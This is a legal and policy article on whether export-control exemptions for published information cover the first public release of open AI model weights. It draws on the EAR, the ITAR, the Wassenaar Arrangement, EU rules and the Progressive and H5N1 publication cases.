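# Export Control Exemptions for Published Information and the Legal Status of Open Model Weights

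## Export controls, model weights and the problem of publication

Export controls are laws that restrict sending sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge out of a country. Governments use them to keep weapons, and civilian products that help people make weapons, away from rival states and armed groups. Most of these laws exempt publicly available information, so sending a physics textbook abroad usually doesn't require a licence.

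For decades that exemption mattered mainly to scientists, cryptographers and their publishers. It now also matters to AI developers, because some publish their models as files anyone can download, and because American and Chinese officials have tried since 2025 to bring advanced models under export control. The legal position of these files depends on whether a person needs the government's permission to publish something for the first time, a question much older than AI.

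### How an export control works

The modern American system began in 1940, when Congress let the president control exports of military equipment. As the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) recounts, Congress extended this power during the war to civilian goods and "technical data", and in 1949 it passed the first comprehensive peacetime controls. Most export controls now fall under two sets of rules. The State Department licenses arms exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover "dual-use" items, those with both civil and military uses.

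The EAR centres on a control list. Each entry has a classification number, a description of the item and a reason for control, such as national security or missile technology. An exporter finds the item on the list, then looks up the destination in a chart of countries. If the chart marks that country for the item's reason for control, the exporter needs a licence unless an exception applies. Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a transaction needs no licence unless the regulations affirmatively require one.

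Whether an export needs a licence depends on more than the list. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* tells exporters to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. An item not on the list can still need a licence if the buyer is a weapons programme. Commerce can refer licence applications to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and officials consider the particular buyer and country.

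Other states run similar systems, and several dozen coordinate their control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement that replaced a stricter Cold War committee in the 1990s. Wassenaar members cannot veto one another's exports.

Export controls cover knowledge as well as physical goods. The definition in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* includes any "transmission" out of the United States, so emailing a blueprint abroad is an export. It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. An engineer in Ohio who explains a controlled manufacturing process to a Chinese citizen on a work visa has, in law, exported it to China. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons for this purpose, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed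 export applications in 2019, about 4% of all the applications it received, and that about 44% of the deemed export applications concerned Chinese nationals.

### Weights, hosted access and downloadable files

A modern AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a very long series of calculations. Model weights are the numbers that govern those calculations. A computer sets them during training by adjusting them repeatedly against a huge number of examples, so the developer does not write them by hand. The weights fit in a file, and they make up a working model when combined with the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the calculations connect.

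Training is the expensive part, and one measure of its scale is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations involved, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, an AI research institute, estimates about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. Rule-makers like this measure because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. But it is a rough guide to ability. Kimi K2.5 used little more than a quarter of GPT-4's training compute, yet it scores 148 on Epoch AI's general capability index, while the original GPT-4 scores 126.

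A developer can make a finished model available in two ways. The first is hosted access, where the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers send in questions and get back answers through a website or a programming interface (API). Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, notes that American frontier laboratories have traditionally worked this way. The developer can watch for abuse, close an account, or shut down the whole service. Whether serving a foreign customer this way counts as an export is a separate question. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), foreign use of American software over the internet had not generally counted as an export until June 2026, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to hosted models from Anthropic.

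The other way is to release the weights openly, so that anyone can download and run them, whatever the licence says about other rights. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another arm of the Commerce Department, described the consequences of such a release in *Background*, a chapter of its report on open models. Users can customise the model, often by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on new data. Fine-tuning can teach a model a neglected language, but it can also remove the safeguards that made the model refuse dangerous requests. Users can also run the model on their own machines, which means that a hospital need not send patient records to an outside company, but also that the developer cannot see how anyone uses the model.

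"Open weights" covers less than "open source", a term that traditionally implies the release of everything needed to rebuild a system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. Withholding that information does little for security, since users need the weights to run or alter a model but don't need to know how it was trained. Licence terms also do little to restrict use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that people in China put Meta's open models to military use although the licence forbade it.

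### How close open models are to the frontier

Few governments would care who published open models if those models were years out of date. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far the best open models lagged on 3 December 2026 by finding the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. The leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached those scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind the true frontier could be greater.

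Other measures give broadly similar figures. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026. The lag is longer for hacking skills, which worry governments most. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of half a year earlier. Even so, in a test that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists for October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

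In August 2026 four of the five best open models were Chinese, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a bulletin from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. Chinese developers give the weights away to win users, and hope to earn money on cloud and support services. This gives opponents of American controls a familiar argument. Since 1969 Congress has told officials to consider "foreign availability", on the ground that a control on something buyers can get elsewhere fails in its purpose and loses American firms the sale. An American model with no foreign equal would not meet that test, and foreign availability bears only on whether a control is wise, whereas public availability takes an item out of the rules.

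### A file with no recipient

Suppose a licensing officer had to decide whether to allow the public release of a set of model weights. The officer could find out what the item is, but it would be available immediately in every country with an internet connection, including embargoed ones. Nobody, including the developer, would know who would receive the weights or what they would do with them, especially once people began sharing copies. The officer therefore could not restrict the licence to particular buyers or set conditions on particular uses, and could only allow the release or forbid it.

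A mistake is also permanent, because people who have downloaded the weights can go on sharing them by other routes after the developer takes them down from a website. By contrast, an exporter of machine tools can stop sending spare parts, and a hosted service can cut a customer off. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, where users pass pieces of a file directly to one another and no single party controls the distribution.

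*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that export controls work reasonably well on material, traceable objects and much less well on software that anyone can copy, as the failure to contain strong encryption in the 1990s showed. The comparison is fair for copying but weaker for use, because an encryption program ran on any home computer, whereas the largest models need data-centre hardware. NTIA similarly observed that large and heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which affects how well takedown requests work. This hardware constraint may not last long for any given level of ability. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards caught up with the frontier within a year.

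A government's one good chance to restrict open weights comes before the first upload, when it knows least about the model. NTIA warned that the evidence to justify a restriction might appear only after a model's release, since most research on what these models can do uses models already released. A staged release that starts with vetted researchers or hosted customers would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, because hosted customers cannot alter the weights as later users will.

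### Two readings of the exemption

BIS recommends that exporters determine early on whether their technology or software is publicly available. If it is, it falls outside the EAR, with a few exceptions, and the exporter doesn't need to go on to the questions about countries and buyers. This raises the question of whether the EAR applies to the act of making it public.

On a narrow reading, the exemption covers only information that is already public. A developer who uploads new weights is therefore exporting unpublished information and needs any licence the control list requires. People who later share the file don't need a licence, because by then it is public. On a wide reading, the exemption also covers first publication, so the developer doesn't need a licence either.

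The American rules can be read narrowly or widely. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, information is exempt when it "has been made available to the public", which suggests that publication must already have happened. But the same provision lists posting on the internet as a way of publishing, and it allows an author to send an unpublished manuscript to a foreign journal. The Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, an official set of questions and answers that used to accompany the rule, leaned towards the wider reading. According to its answers, a researcher's planned publication would make the results public, and no licence was necessary.

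Both readings have awkward results. Under the wide one, a company may need a licence to send its weights to a single laboratory in Shanghai but not to publish them for everyone, including that laboratory. Under the narrow one, the exemption is nearly worthless to the first publisher, who needs it most, since every set of weights begins as a private file. The choice may matter less for scientific ideas, because others can often work them out for themselves. Weights come from one costly training run and outsiders cannot easily reproduce them, so the rule on first publication determines whether the public gets that model at all.

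### Prior restraint and the levels of scrutiny

In the United States, the narrow reading also raises a constitutional problem. The First Amendment bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", and courts have long been most suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules or orders that forbid speech or require permission for it in advance. An ordinary law punishes a speaker after a trial, when the public has already heard the words, but a prior restraint may keep the public from ever hearing them. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

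Licensing schemes also let an official suppress speech by delaying a decision on an application. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court therefore required a short fixed deadline, a prompt ruling by a judge, and that the censor bear the burden of going to court. Export licensing developed around commerce and has looser deadlines. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies have up to 90 days to settle their disputes over an application, and there is no time limit if one of them appeals to the president.

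When a law burdens speech, courts also decide how strong the government's justification must be. Strict scrutiny, the hardest test, generally applies to laws that single out speech for its content. The government must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than that interest requires, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny applies when a law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its content, as when a man burned his draft card in protest and the government prosecuted him to protect the draft system. Under this test, an important interest is enough if the burden on speech is not much greater than necessary. A law that does not burden speech need only be a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim, and such laws nearly always survive.

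The legal treatment of weights depends almost entirely on which test a court would choose. A judge who saw a release as the communication of knowledge might start from prior restraint. A judge who thought the government was concerned only with what the file does when a computer runs it would more likely apply intermediate scrutiny, and one who saw no speech in a table of numbers would require very little justification from the government. Vagle thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

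## How export regimes exempt published information

Most exemptions for public information derive from the same few sentences, which cover information that is already public. The exemptions rarely address the act of publishing it, so lawyers have to work out for each regime whether first publication is also exempt.

### The Wassenaar notes and the lists that copy them

The Wassenaar list has separate notes for technology and software. Technology here means the information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. The General Technology Note, as reproduced in Global Affairs Canada's export control guide, exempts basic scientific research, anything "in the public domain", and the information needed for a patent application. The General Software Note exempts programs "in the public domain". It also exempts programs that shops sell from stock to anyone and that buyers can install without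 much help, but this retail exemption does not cover encryption products.

In export control, "in the public domain" describes technology or software "which has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as such a restriction, so a textbook on sale is in the public domain even though its publisher owns the copyright. In copyright law, the term describes works that nobody owns. The export control definition doesn't specify who must be able to get the material or by what route. It also uses the past tense, and neither note covers a person who is about to make something available. Members agreed the current list in 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*, but the arrangement is non-binding, so each government settles that question in its own law.

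The research exemption applies even if the research has not yet been published, so a physicist can publish basic research for the first time without a licence. But Wassenaar defines such research as work done mainly to learn the fundamental principles of phenomena, with no specific practical aim, which excludes most of what a company does when it trains a model to sell. The exemption also appears only in the technology note, so it does not cover weights if they are software.

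Three other groups of states coordinate controls on the most dangerous weapons: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime. All three exempt technology in the public domain and basic scientific research. The Australian Government (2021) reproduces the nuclear version in its national list, without the exemption for patent applications that Wassenaar and the Australia Group allow. None of these clauses deals with first publication either.

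The European Union merges all these lists into Annex I of Regulation 2021/821. The latest version, the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025), binds every member state directly. According to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), it incorporates changes that the nuclear, missile and Wassenaar groups made during 2024. It keeps the public-domain exemption in nearly the same words as Wassenaar. But the regulation defines exporting differently, to include making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. A French laboratory that posts controlled weights on an open website therefore exports them when they become public, and the exemption helps only if it already applies at that moment. Dutch officials thought the exemption did not yet apply when they required a licence for a set of influenza papers. A first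 publisher has a weaker legal position in the EU than in the United States.

Some national laws deal with publication directly. Section 8 of Britain's Export Control Act 2002 stops ministers from regulating the communication of public information, or making information public, unless the interference is necessary and no greater than necessary. Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act 2012 requires approval to publish listed military technology but lets people publish dual-use technology unless the defence minister forbids it in a particular case. China, which is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, has its own exemption.

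### What "published" means in the EAR

The American dual-use rules approach the matter through jurisdiction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out what is "subject to the EAR", and section 734.3(b)(3) places six kinds of information and software outside that phrase:

- published material
- the results of fundamental research
- the content of catalogue courses and their teaching laboratories
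- patents and open patent applications
- non-proprietary system descriptions
- certain telemetry data

The preceding paragraph also excludes printed matter, including sheet music and children's painting books. These exclusions cover items, not conduct, so an American who helps a foreign missile programme can still break the rules even if every document involved came from a library.

Under section 734.7(a), unclassified material is "published" when it has been made available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. The section lists ways to do this, including subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and websites available to the public. The list is not exhaustive, since it opens with "such as". An author can also send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to permitted recipients before publication, including journal reviewers, conference organisers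 and researchers doing fundamental research, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance.

Price matters less than it used to. Under the official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a seller of specialist software needed no licence if the price did not exceed the cost of production and distribution, or if a public library held the software. The current rule requires only that any individual who wants to buy it can do so.

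Another change in wording affects first publication. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout from an association of American research universities, reprints an earlier version of section 734.3, which excluded items "already published or will be published". The current version has only "are published". The present definitions date from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). Read literally, they favour the narrow reading, because they no longer mention planned publication. But BIS presented the 2016 rule as a way to make compliance easier and cut unnecessary burdens, which would be a strange way to describe a new duty to get a licence before publishing.

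BIS has also made exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make a gun, both of which stay under control after publication. A lawyer defending the wide reading would argue that these exceptions are needed only if posting a file normally removes it from control. The argument isn't conclusive, because the exceptions would also be needed on the narrow reading, to stop everyone after the first publisher from copying the files freely. First publication is probably exempt under the EAR, but the regulation doesn't say so clearly.

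### Research before publication

Section 734.8 is clearer about unpublished work. It excludes from control technology and software that arise during, or result from, fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A researcher who meets those conditions can show results to a foreign colleague months before a paper comes out, and then publish the paper, without an export license.

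A project can easily lose the exclusion. According to LBNL's *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, guidance for staff of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a project falls outside it if a sponsor or the government must approve publication, or if the team has accepted limits on members' citizenship. Section 734.8 does allow a sponsor to delay a paper briefly to protect patent rights, or to check that it doesn't inadvertently reveal the sponsor's confidential information. Researchers who voluntarily submit work for government review also keep the exclusion if they release the work consistently with that review. An AI laboratory that invites government testers to examine a model before release could cite this provision.

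It is harder to say whether a laboratory could claim the fundamental research exclusion at all. Section 734.8 does not confine fundamental research to universities, and one of its notes expressly mentions companies. Under the same note, though, results become subject to the EAR once a company decides to keep them proprietary. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* advises that research results are exempt "regardless of whether or not they are published", but the regulation requires at least an intention to publish. A laboratory that has released every model in a series, along with its methods, has a plausible case. A company that sells hosted access to most of its models and decides late on to release one has a poor case, because it does not "ordinarily" publish that kind of result.

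### The ITAR and approval before release

The military rules have an older and narrower exemption, which was section 120.11 until the U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) rearranged the definitions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.34 Public domain*, information is in the public domain if it "is published" and generally accessible through one of eight channels, including bookshops, open subscriptions, libraries, patents and conferences in the United States. The list is closed, and websites are not on it. Someone posting technical data online would most naturally rely on the channel for public release "in any form", which requires prior approval from the responsible government agency. The channel for fundamental research covers only accredited American institutions of higher learning, so a company laboratory cannot use it.

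The State Department has taken both positions on whether an author who publishes through a bookshop or a library also needs approval. In 1996 it was defending its controls against Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code. Bernstein argued that the exemption was circular because nothing could enter the public domain without the government's permission. Export Law Blog's *That Was Then; This is Now* (2015) quotes the department as calling his reading "by far the most un-reasonable interpretation of the provision".

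Nineteen years later the department gave much the same interpretation. In *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), the U.S. Department of State proposed a paragraph requiring anyone who wanted to make technical data public to first get approval from one of several government offices, and described the requirement as "not new". The proposal would also have made it a violation to pass on public data knowing that nobody had approved its release. Rosenberg and Cushing (2017), in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, pointed out that the department had repealed an explicit pre-publication requirement in the 1980s. The department never adopted the proposal.

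Rosenberg and Cushing represented Stagg P.C., a law firm that advises on export controls. Stagg wanted to use technical data from books and libraries in its talks and on its website, but feared prosecution because nobody had approved the data's original release. The government would not rule out prosecution. The government's lawyer argued in court that foreigners are more likely to find a detail if it is moved from an obscure journal to the internet.

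In *Stagg P.C. v. U.S. Dep't of State* (2019), the trial judge, Failla, held that data in a library is in the public domain whether or not anyone approved its release. She added that an online collection can be a library, but the internet as a whole is not one. She also held that uploading controlled data to the public internet is a deemed export, because it releases the data to foreign persons in the United States. On appeal, in *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020), Leval agreed with her about books and libraries. He wrote that nothing in the ITAR made public-domain status depend on prior authorisation, so the State Department's 2015 statement to the contrary had no effect. The appeals court then dismissed the case as moot and vacated Failla's judgment, so her view of uploading has only persuasive force.

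On appeal, the judges ruled only on the republication of data from books and libraries. They did not decide whether the licensing requirement itself was unconstitutional, as Stagg had asked them to declare, or what happens when someone releases private data for the first time. For example, an engineer might write a book about missile guidance and supply it only to American bookshops. If no foreigner reads it before it goes on sale, it is arguably in the public domain by the time any export takes place. The State Department would presumably answer that putting the book on sale is itself the release that needs a licence. The engineer's argument would be weaker for posting the same text on a website. Testing either argument would be risky, because a wilful violation can bring up to twenty years in prison.

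### Why governments exempt public information

Export regimes exempt published information partly because controlling it would be futile. A licence requirement cannot stop a foreign government from reading what is already in a library, and enforcing one would burden honest exporters for no gain. This reasoning does not cover first publication, which is when a control would work best. The case for allowing first publication without a licence rests on the needs of science and on free speech.

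In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel responded to officials' worries that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from American universities. It argued that the country's security depended more on the speed of its research than on secrecy. This argument became American policy in 1985, when President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If federally funded fundamental research needs control for security reasons, the government is supposed to classify it. It is not supposed to restrict unclassified papers by other means unless a statute provides for it.

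The definition of fundamental research in section 734.8 follows NSDD-189, but the directive gives AI companies limited support. It distinguishes fundamental research from industrial development, design and production, and training a commercial model has much in common with these activities. The directive is also a policy statement that a later president could withdraw.

Free speech is a firmer basis for the exemptions, because courts have relied on them when upholding export controls. In *United States v. Chi Mak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit upheld the ITAR's controls on technical data under intermediate scrutiny. Failla quotes the court's observation that the rules exempt the information with the strongest First Amendment protection, such as published scholarly works. If officials read those exemptions so narrowly that every first publication needed a licence, they would weaken their own defence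 of the remaining controls.

### The Berman Amendment

Information that is not subject to export controls can still be restricted by sanctions, which are administered mainly by the Treasury Department. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* warns researchers that sending even public information to an embargoed country may require a licence.

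For most publications, the Berman Amendment removes that obstacle. Passed in 1988 and widened in 1994, it bars the president from using the main sanctions statutes to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials" in any format or medium. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia relied on it when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok, so it can protect material that people exchange through an online service.

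The amendment applies whether or not a work is already public, but Treasury's rules require the work to have been "fully created and in existence" when the transaction took place. An American may sell a finished film to a distributor in Iran but generally may not make one to the distributor's order. Sanctions law therefore permits the first publication of a finished work, and it is clearer on this point than most export regimes.

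The answer is less clear for weights. The amendment does not protect exports that the government controls for national security under other law, and Treasury's Iran regulations withhold the protection from software subject to the EAR. If posted weights are "published", they are not subject to the EAR, so Treasury's exclusion does not apply. Their publisher would still need to persuade a court that a model is informational material rather than a tool or a service. Fine-tuning a model for an Iranian customer would raise the further objection that the model did not exist when the customer ordered it.

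### One model, four kinds of release

Suppose an American laboratory has trained a model whose weights are covered by an entry on the control list. Without such an entry, most exports would need no licence anyway.

Export law sorts intangible items into technology and software, and weights fit neither category neatly. They aren't instructions that someone wrote, as software is, and they aren't quite information about how to make something, as technology is. BIS treated them as technology when it created a control-list entry for them, 4E091, in 2025. The EAR's definition of "published" covers both categories, so the classification doesn't affect whether weights meet it, but it does affect how other rules apply. Wassenaar's research exemption applies only to technology, and its retail exemption only to software. The American rule on deemed exports covers technology and source code but not object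 code, the machine-readable form of a program.

| Kind of release | Wassenaar: "in the public domain"? | EAR: "published"? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain download | Yes, once the file is up; unsettled for the upload | Yes, once the file is up; unsettled for the upload |
| Download after approval of each applicant | No if recipients may not share the file; otherwise unsettled | No if the laboratory turns people away; unsettled if it approves everyone |
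| Licence that bars some users | Unsettled; depends on the terms | Unsettled; depends on the terms |
| Hosted access only | No | No; unsettled whether there is any export |

**Plain download.** Once the laboratory puts the file on an open website and lets anyone copy and share it, the file meets both definitions, and people who pass it on need no licence. It is harder to settle whether the upload itself is exempt. The EAR generally defines an export as a transmission out of the country or a release to a foreign person inside it. If the laboratory uploads the file to a server in Virginia and then opens the page to the public, no outsider receives the weights until everyone can. The first export would then be of a file that "has been made available to the public", even on a strict reading of those words.

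BIS could reply that opening the page is the export. Its rule for encryption software, section 734.17, treats making such code available online to people abroad as an export unless the publisher takes precautions. The lack of a similar rule for other files suggests that posting them is not an export, but Failla treated uploading as a deemed export under the ITAR without any special wording. The argument from timing fails if the laboratory first copies the unreleased weights to a server in Ireland.

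**Download after approval.** Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. A laboratory that picks its recipients has not made the weights available to the public, so the EAR exemption does not apply, even if every approved person may share them. The Wassenaar definition is looser because it depends on whether people may pass the material on and does not mention the public. A laboratory that allowed its approved users to share freely could claim to meet the literal wording, although the term "public domain" fits poorly with a file that strangers cannot get. If approval is automatic and the form collects only a name and an email address, the position under the EAR is much closer to that of a plain download.

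A laboratory that plans a full release later may also be able to share a model's weights with some researchers first. The EAR lets authors send unpublished material to researchers doing fundamental research, if they intend to make it public once a journal or conference accepts it. The permitted material includes "some other representation of knowledge", which might cover weights. However, the acceptance condition suits papers better than models, since most laboratories decide for themselves when to release a model.

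About a week after Meta announced LLaMA, the model's weights leaked and people began sharing them over BitTorrent. Had an export control applied, it would have been unclear whether the leaked copies were "published", because anyone could get them but Meta had not lifted its restrictions on sharing. Leval's reasoning would favour people who republished the file, since he refused to make authorisation a condition of public-domain status, but he was interpreting the ITAR and dealing with books.

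**A licence that bars some users.** Anyone can download the file, but the licence excludes certain people or uses. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, withheld rights from people and companies based in the European Union. A term that forbids military use limits what recipients do with the weights but still lets them pass the file on, so it should not matter under either definition. But a term that forbids giving the file to anyone in a named country plainly restricts further dissemination.

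The laboratory could reply that its licence only exercises copyright, and that the Wassenaar definition disregards copyright restrictions. The State Department's 2015 proposal took the same approach, although section 734.7 doesn't mention copyright. But it is doubtful whether copyright protects weights, because no human author chooses the numbers. If it doesn't, the licence is only a contract, and the Wassenaar exception for copyright doesn't apply. This result is perverse for security, because a developer that tries to keep its model from hostile users may lose an exemption that another developer keeps by releasing a similar model without conditions.

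When a laboratory offers only hosted access, the weights stay on its servers, so they are neither published nor in the public domain. The laboratory may not need an exemption, however, because foreign customers receive answers to their questions, not the weights. The EAR counts an inspection as a release only if it "reveals" technology or source code. Copying the weights to a data centre abroad is still an ordinary export, and letting a foreign engineer in California examine them is a deemed export if they are technology.

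The Commerce Department's controls on Anthropic's hosted models in June 2026 broke with this understanding. One existing rule could support an argument for such controls. Since December 2024, section 734.19 has controlled "software keys", which let a customer use a program, in the same way as the program itself, and an API key similarly lets a customer use a model. But the section appears to be about keys that unlock a copy the customer already holds, and it refers to software and hardware, whereas BIS classed weights as technology.

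## Controls on scientific publication: the hydrogen bomb article and the H5N1 papers

Governments rarely try to stop a technical publication before it appears, so courts have had few chances to decide whether first publication needs permission. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, under a secrecy law with no exemption for public information. In 2012 the Dutch government made a virologist apply for an export licence before he sent a paper to a journal, although the law it relied on exempts both public information and basic research.

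### Restricted data

The American case arose under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts disclosure at home as well as abroad and so is not an export control. The Act protects "restricted data", defined as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Data stays restricted unless the government declassifies it or removes it from the category.

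Most government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them. Restricted data is secret without any such decision, so lawyers call it "born secret". Read literally, the definition covers a weapon design that a physicist works out on her own without ever seeing a government document, or one that an amateur pieces together from library books. The definition has no equivalent of the EAR's exclusion for published information.

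The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to communicate, transmit or disclose restricted data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. The government can also ask a court for an injunction to stop a disclosure before it happens.

### The injunction against The Progressive

Howard Morland was a freelance writer with no security clearance. In February 1979 he finished "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin. The magazine's editor thought secrecy about nuclear weapons kept the public out of decisions it ought to make. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials replied within days that much of it was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

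The magazine argued that the article contained only public information that any diligent person could find. According to the trial judge's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the government replied that nobody had ever published the core of the article, and that it could restrain even public information if someone drew it together in a way that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. Hans Bethe, a leading nuclear physicist, stated in an affidavit supporting the government that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in the manuscript, and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programme knew them.

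Warren relied mainly on the government's first answer. He identified concepts in the article that were vital to the bomb and that he could not find in any public source. He therefore didn't have to decide whether the government could restrain a pure compilation of public facts, though he had some sympathy for the idea. He wrote that Morland had needed expertise to recognise which facts mattered and to guess correctly when the facts ran out.

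Judge Warren worried that the article might help a medium-sized country that already had the means to build a hydrogen bomb avoid some failed approaches and get the bomb sooner. Only five countries had one, 26 years after the first American test. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large and sophisticated industry.

Warren justified the prior restraint by citing *Near v. Minnesota*, a 1931 case in which the Supreme Court had said that a government at war might stop a newspaper from publishing troop movements. He thought the technical parts of the article were comparable. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical, because he thought publishing them threatened little more than embarrassment, and because no statute specifically forbade it. But he added that the harm the government had shown would have allowed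 him to issue the injunction even without a statute.

The most questionable part of Warren's reasoning is his comparison of the two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, while wrongly letting it publish might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He gave full weight to the worst outcome but hardly considered how likely it was, even though he had found only that the article might help a country with a large industrial base develop a hydrogen bomb faster. By the same reasoning, a judge could stop almost any technical publication about a catastrophic weapon.

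Warren first offered both sides mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives, an idea from the Federation of American Scientists. When that failed, he issued a preliminary injunction in late March 1979. To his knowledge, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

### How the government lost its reason to sue

The injunction bound only Morland and the magazine, not others who might work out the same ideas. Chuck Hansen, a Californian computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons in his spare time, described much the same design in a letter to a senator. A small newspaper in Madison, the Press Connection, printed the letter on 16 September 1979, and the government announced the next day that it would drop its case. The appeals court dismissed the proceedings on 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh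 Circuit, 1979), and The Progressive published Morland's article in November.

Publishing Hansen's letter did not declassify the information, so on a literal reading the design was still restricted data, and the government could have kept arguing that the magazine had no right to print it. But an injunction is meant to prevent harm, and by then a newspaper had already done whatever harm disclosure could do. The lawsuit may even have hastened the disclosure by drawing public attention to the secret and giving amateurs a reason to look for it.

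The law had no exemption for publicly available information, but the government still could not control information that had become public. The government did delay Morland's article by about eight months, so the law had some effect until someone else published.

A similar injunction might last longer against a laboratory that planned to release model weights, since outsiders cannot easily reproduce them. But a rival could release a different model of similar ability, and a judge would then have to consider whether the injunction still prevented any harm.

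No higher court has ruled on the born-secret doctrine. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for judicial decisions on classification, but it is a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge, which other courts may follow or ignore. Courts have therefore not settled how the doctrine would apply to a model trained only on public text that could correctly explain a weapon design. If the weights counted as data concerning the design of atomic weapons, the Atomic Energy Act would still apply to them even if they qualified as published under the EAR.

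### An export licence for a scientific paper

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed about 53% of those with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread from person to person. With money from the US National Institutes of Health, his team altered the virus's genes and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it could travel between them through the air. Scientists use ferrets because their respiratory system resembles ours. Enemark (2017) points out in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* that none of the ferrets that caught the mutant virus through the air died, and that virologists disagreed about how dangerous it would be to people.

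Fouchier announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted a paper to *Science*, an American journal. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, submitted a similar paper to *Nature*. The American government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both, and the board recommended that the journals leave out details of the methods. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025), the board had no legal authority to control publication.

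Leaving out the details would itself have created an export-control problem. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* (2018) explains that research information becomes subject to American export control if researchers do not publish it openly. The H5N1 researchers would then have needed licences to share the missing methods with foreign health officials, who had some of the best reasons to want them. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 recommended full publication, and in March the American board reversed its position. Charatsis reports in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* that the board split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's paper.

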